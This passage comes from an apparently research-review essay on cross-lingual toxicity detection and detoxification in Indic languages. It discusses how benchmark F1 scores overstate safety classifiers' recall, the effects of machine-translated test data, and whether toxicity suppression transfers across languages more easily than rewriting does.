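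The scores also make the classifiers look better than they are. Two of the six test sets, HarmBench and StrongReject, contain only harmful requests, so a program that flagged every text would score 100 on both. With no harmless texts, F1 depends only on R, the share of harmful requests that the classifier catches:

F1 = 2R / (1 + R)

The smaller version of CREST scored 82.6 on HarmBench in Marathi, which means it caught about 70% of the harmful requests. In English it scored 80.9 and caught about 68%. The scores are close, but the classifier missed nearly a third of the harmful requests in both languages.

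A third set, JBB-Behaviors, has equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, so a model that flagged everything would score 66.7. The Hindi-trained model scored 72.4 in the six Indic languages. Adding Chinese training data raised the average over all six test sets but lowered this score to 69.9, which suggests that the model was flagging too much harmless text. Such a classifier would be a poor filter for detoxification data because it would throw out good rewrites.

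Bansal and Mishra used machine translation for the training data and the six test sets, so the non-English tests in the table would be hard to compare with real posts. They also tried the classifier on IndicSafe, a collection whose safety labels reflect local norms. The smaller version scored 80.5 on the original texts and 83.7 on English translations of them, and the larger one scored 81.8 and 84.9. The loss of about three points is small, but it is an average over languages and is weak evidence about Bengali insults in particular.

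PolyGuard-Qwen, a larger safety classifier, scored 91.4 on English translations of the same test, well above CREST's score on the originals. A Bengali team might therefore do better with the simpler option of translating posts into English and using a strong existing classifier. Dan and colleagues consider this approach competitive but warn that translation can change the meaning, especially in dialect and mixed-language text. Translation could also soften the words a detoxification researcher wants to detect.

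### Why rewriting may be harder to transfer

Suppressing toxic output may transfer between languages more easily than rewriting toxic text does. The main argument for this hypothesis is that a model can avoid toxicity in many ways but has far fewer ways to preserve a particular meaning in neutral words. None of these studies tested both tasks on the same model.

In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the prompt is a Spanish death threat against gay people. mGPT continued the prompt with more abuse before tuning, and with a news report in which a president confirms the deaths of some young people after tuning. This change of subject counts as an improvement because Perspective API scored only the continuation, but it would make the text useless as a rewrite of the threat.

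The shared neurons are a possible mechanism. Lowering their activation can make toxic words less likely in Hindi even if the model has never learned polite Hindi substitutes for them. Rewriting a sentence requires knowing those substitutes and the grammar to fit them in. This would explain why GPT-4's main weakness in Hindi at TextDetox 2025 was failing to preserve meaning.

Other results fit the hypothesis less well. GPT-3.5 had trouble even removing toxicity in Hindi, often leaving insults in place. Hindi was also among the languages that gained least from English preference tuning. Some systems in the TextDetox competitions rewrote text well in languages for which they had no human-written pairs, so rewriting can transfer too, at least between languages a model knows well.

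In a direct test, researchers would train one copy of a multilingual model on English preference pairs and another on English detoxification pairs. Hindi and Bengali speakers would then rate the first copy's continuations and the second copy's rewrites. The researchers should compare each copy with the original model and with a copy trained in the target language, because raw scores on different tasks aren't comparable.

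They should also test how well the preference-tuned copy rewrites toxic sentences. After tuning, mGPT's toxic neurons activated much less in response to toxic prompts. If a model also uses those neurons to detect the insults it has to replace, tuning it for safer output could make it worse at detoxification.
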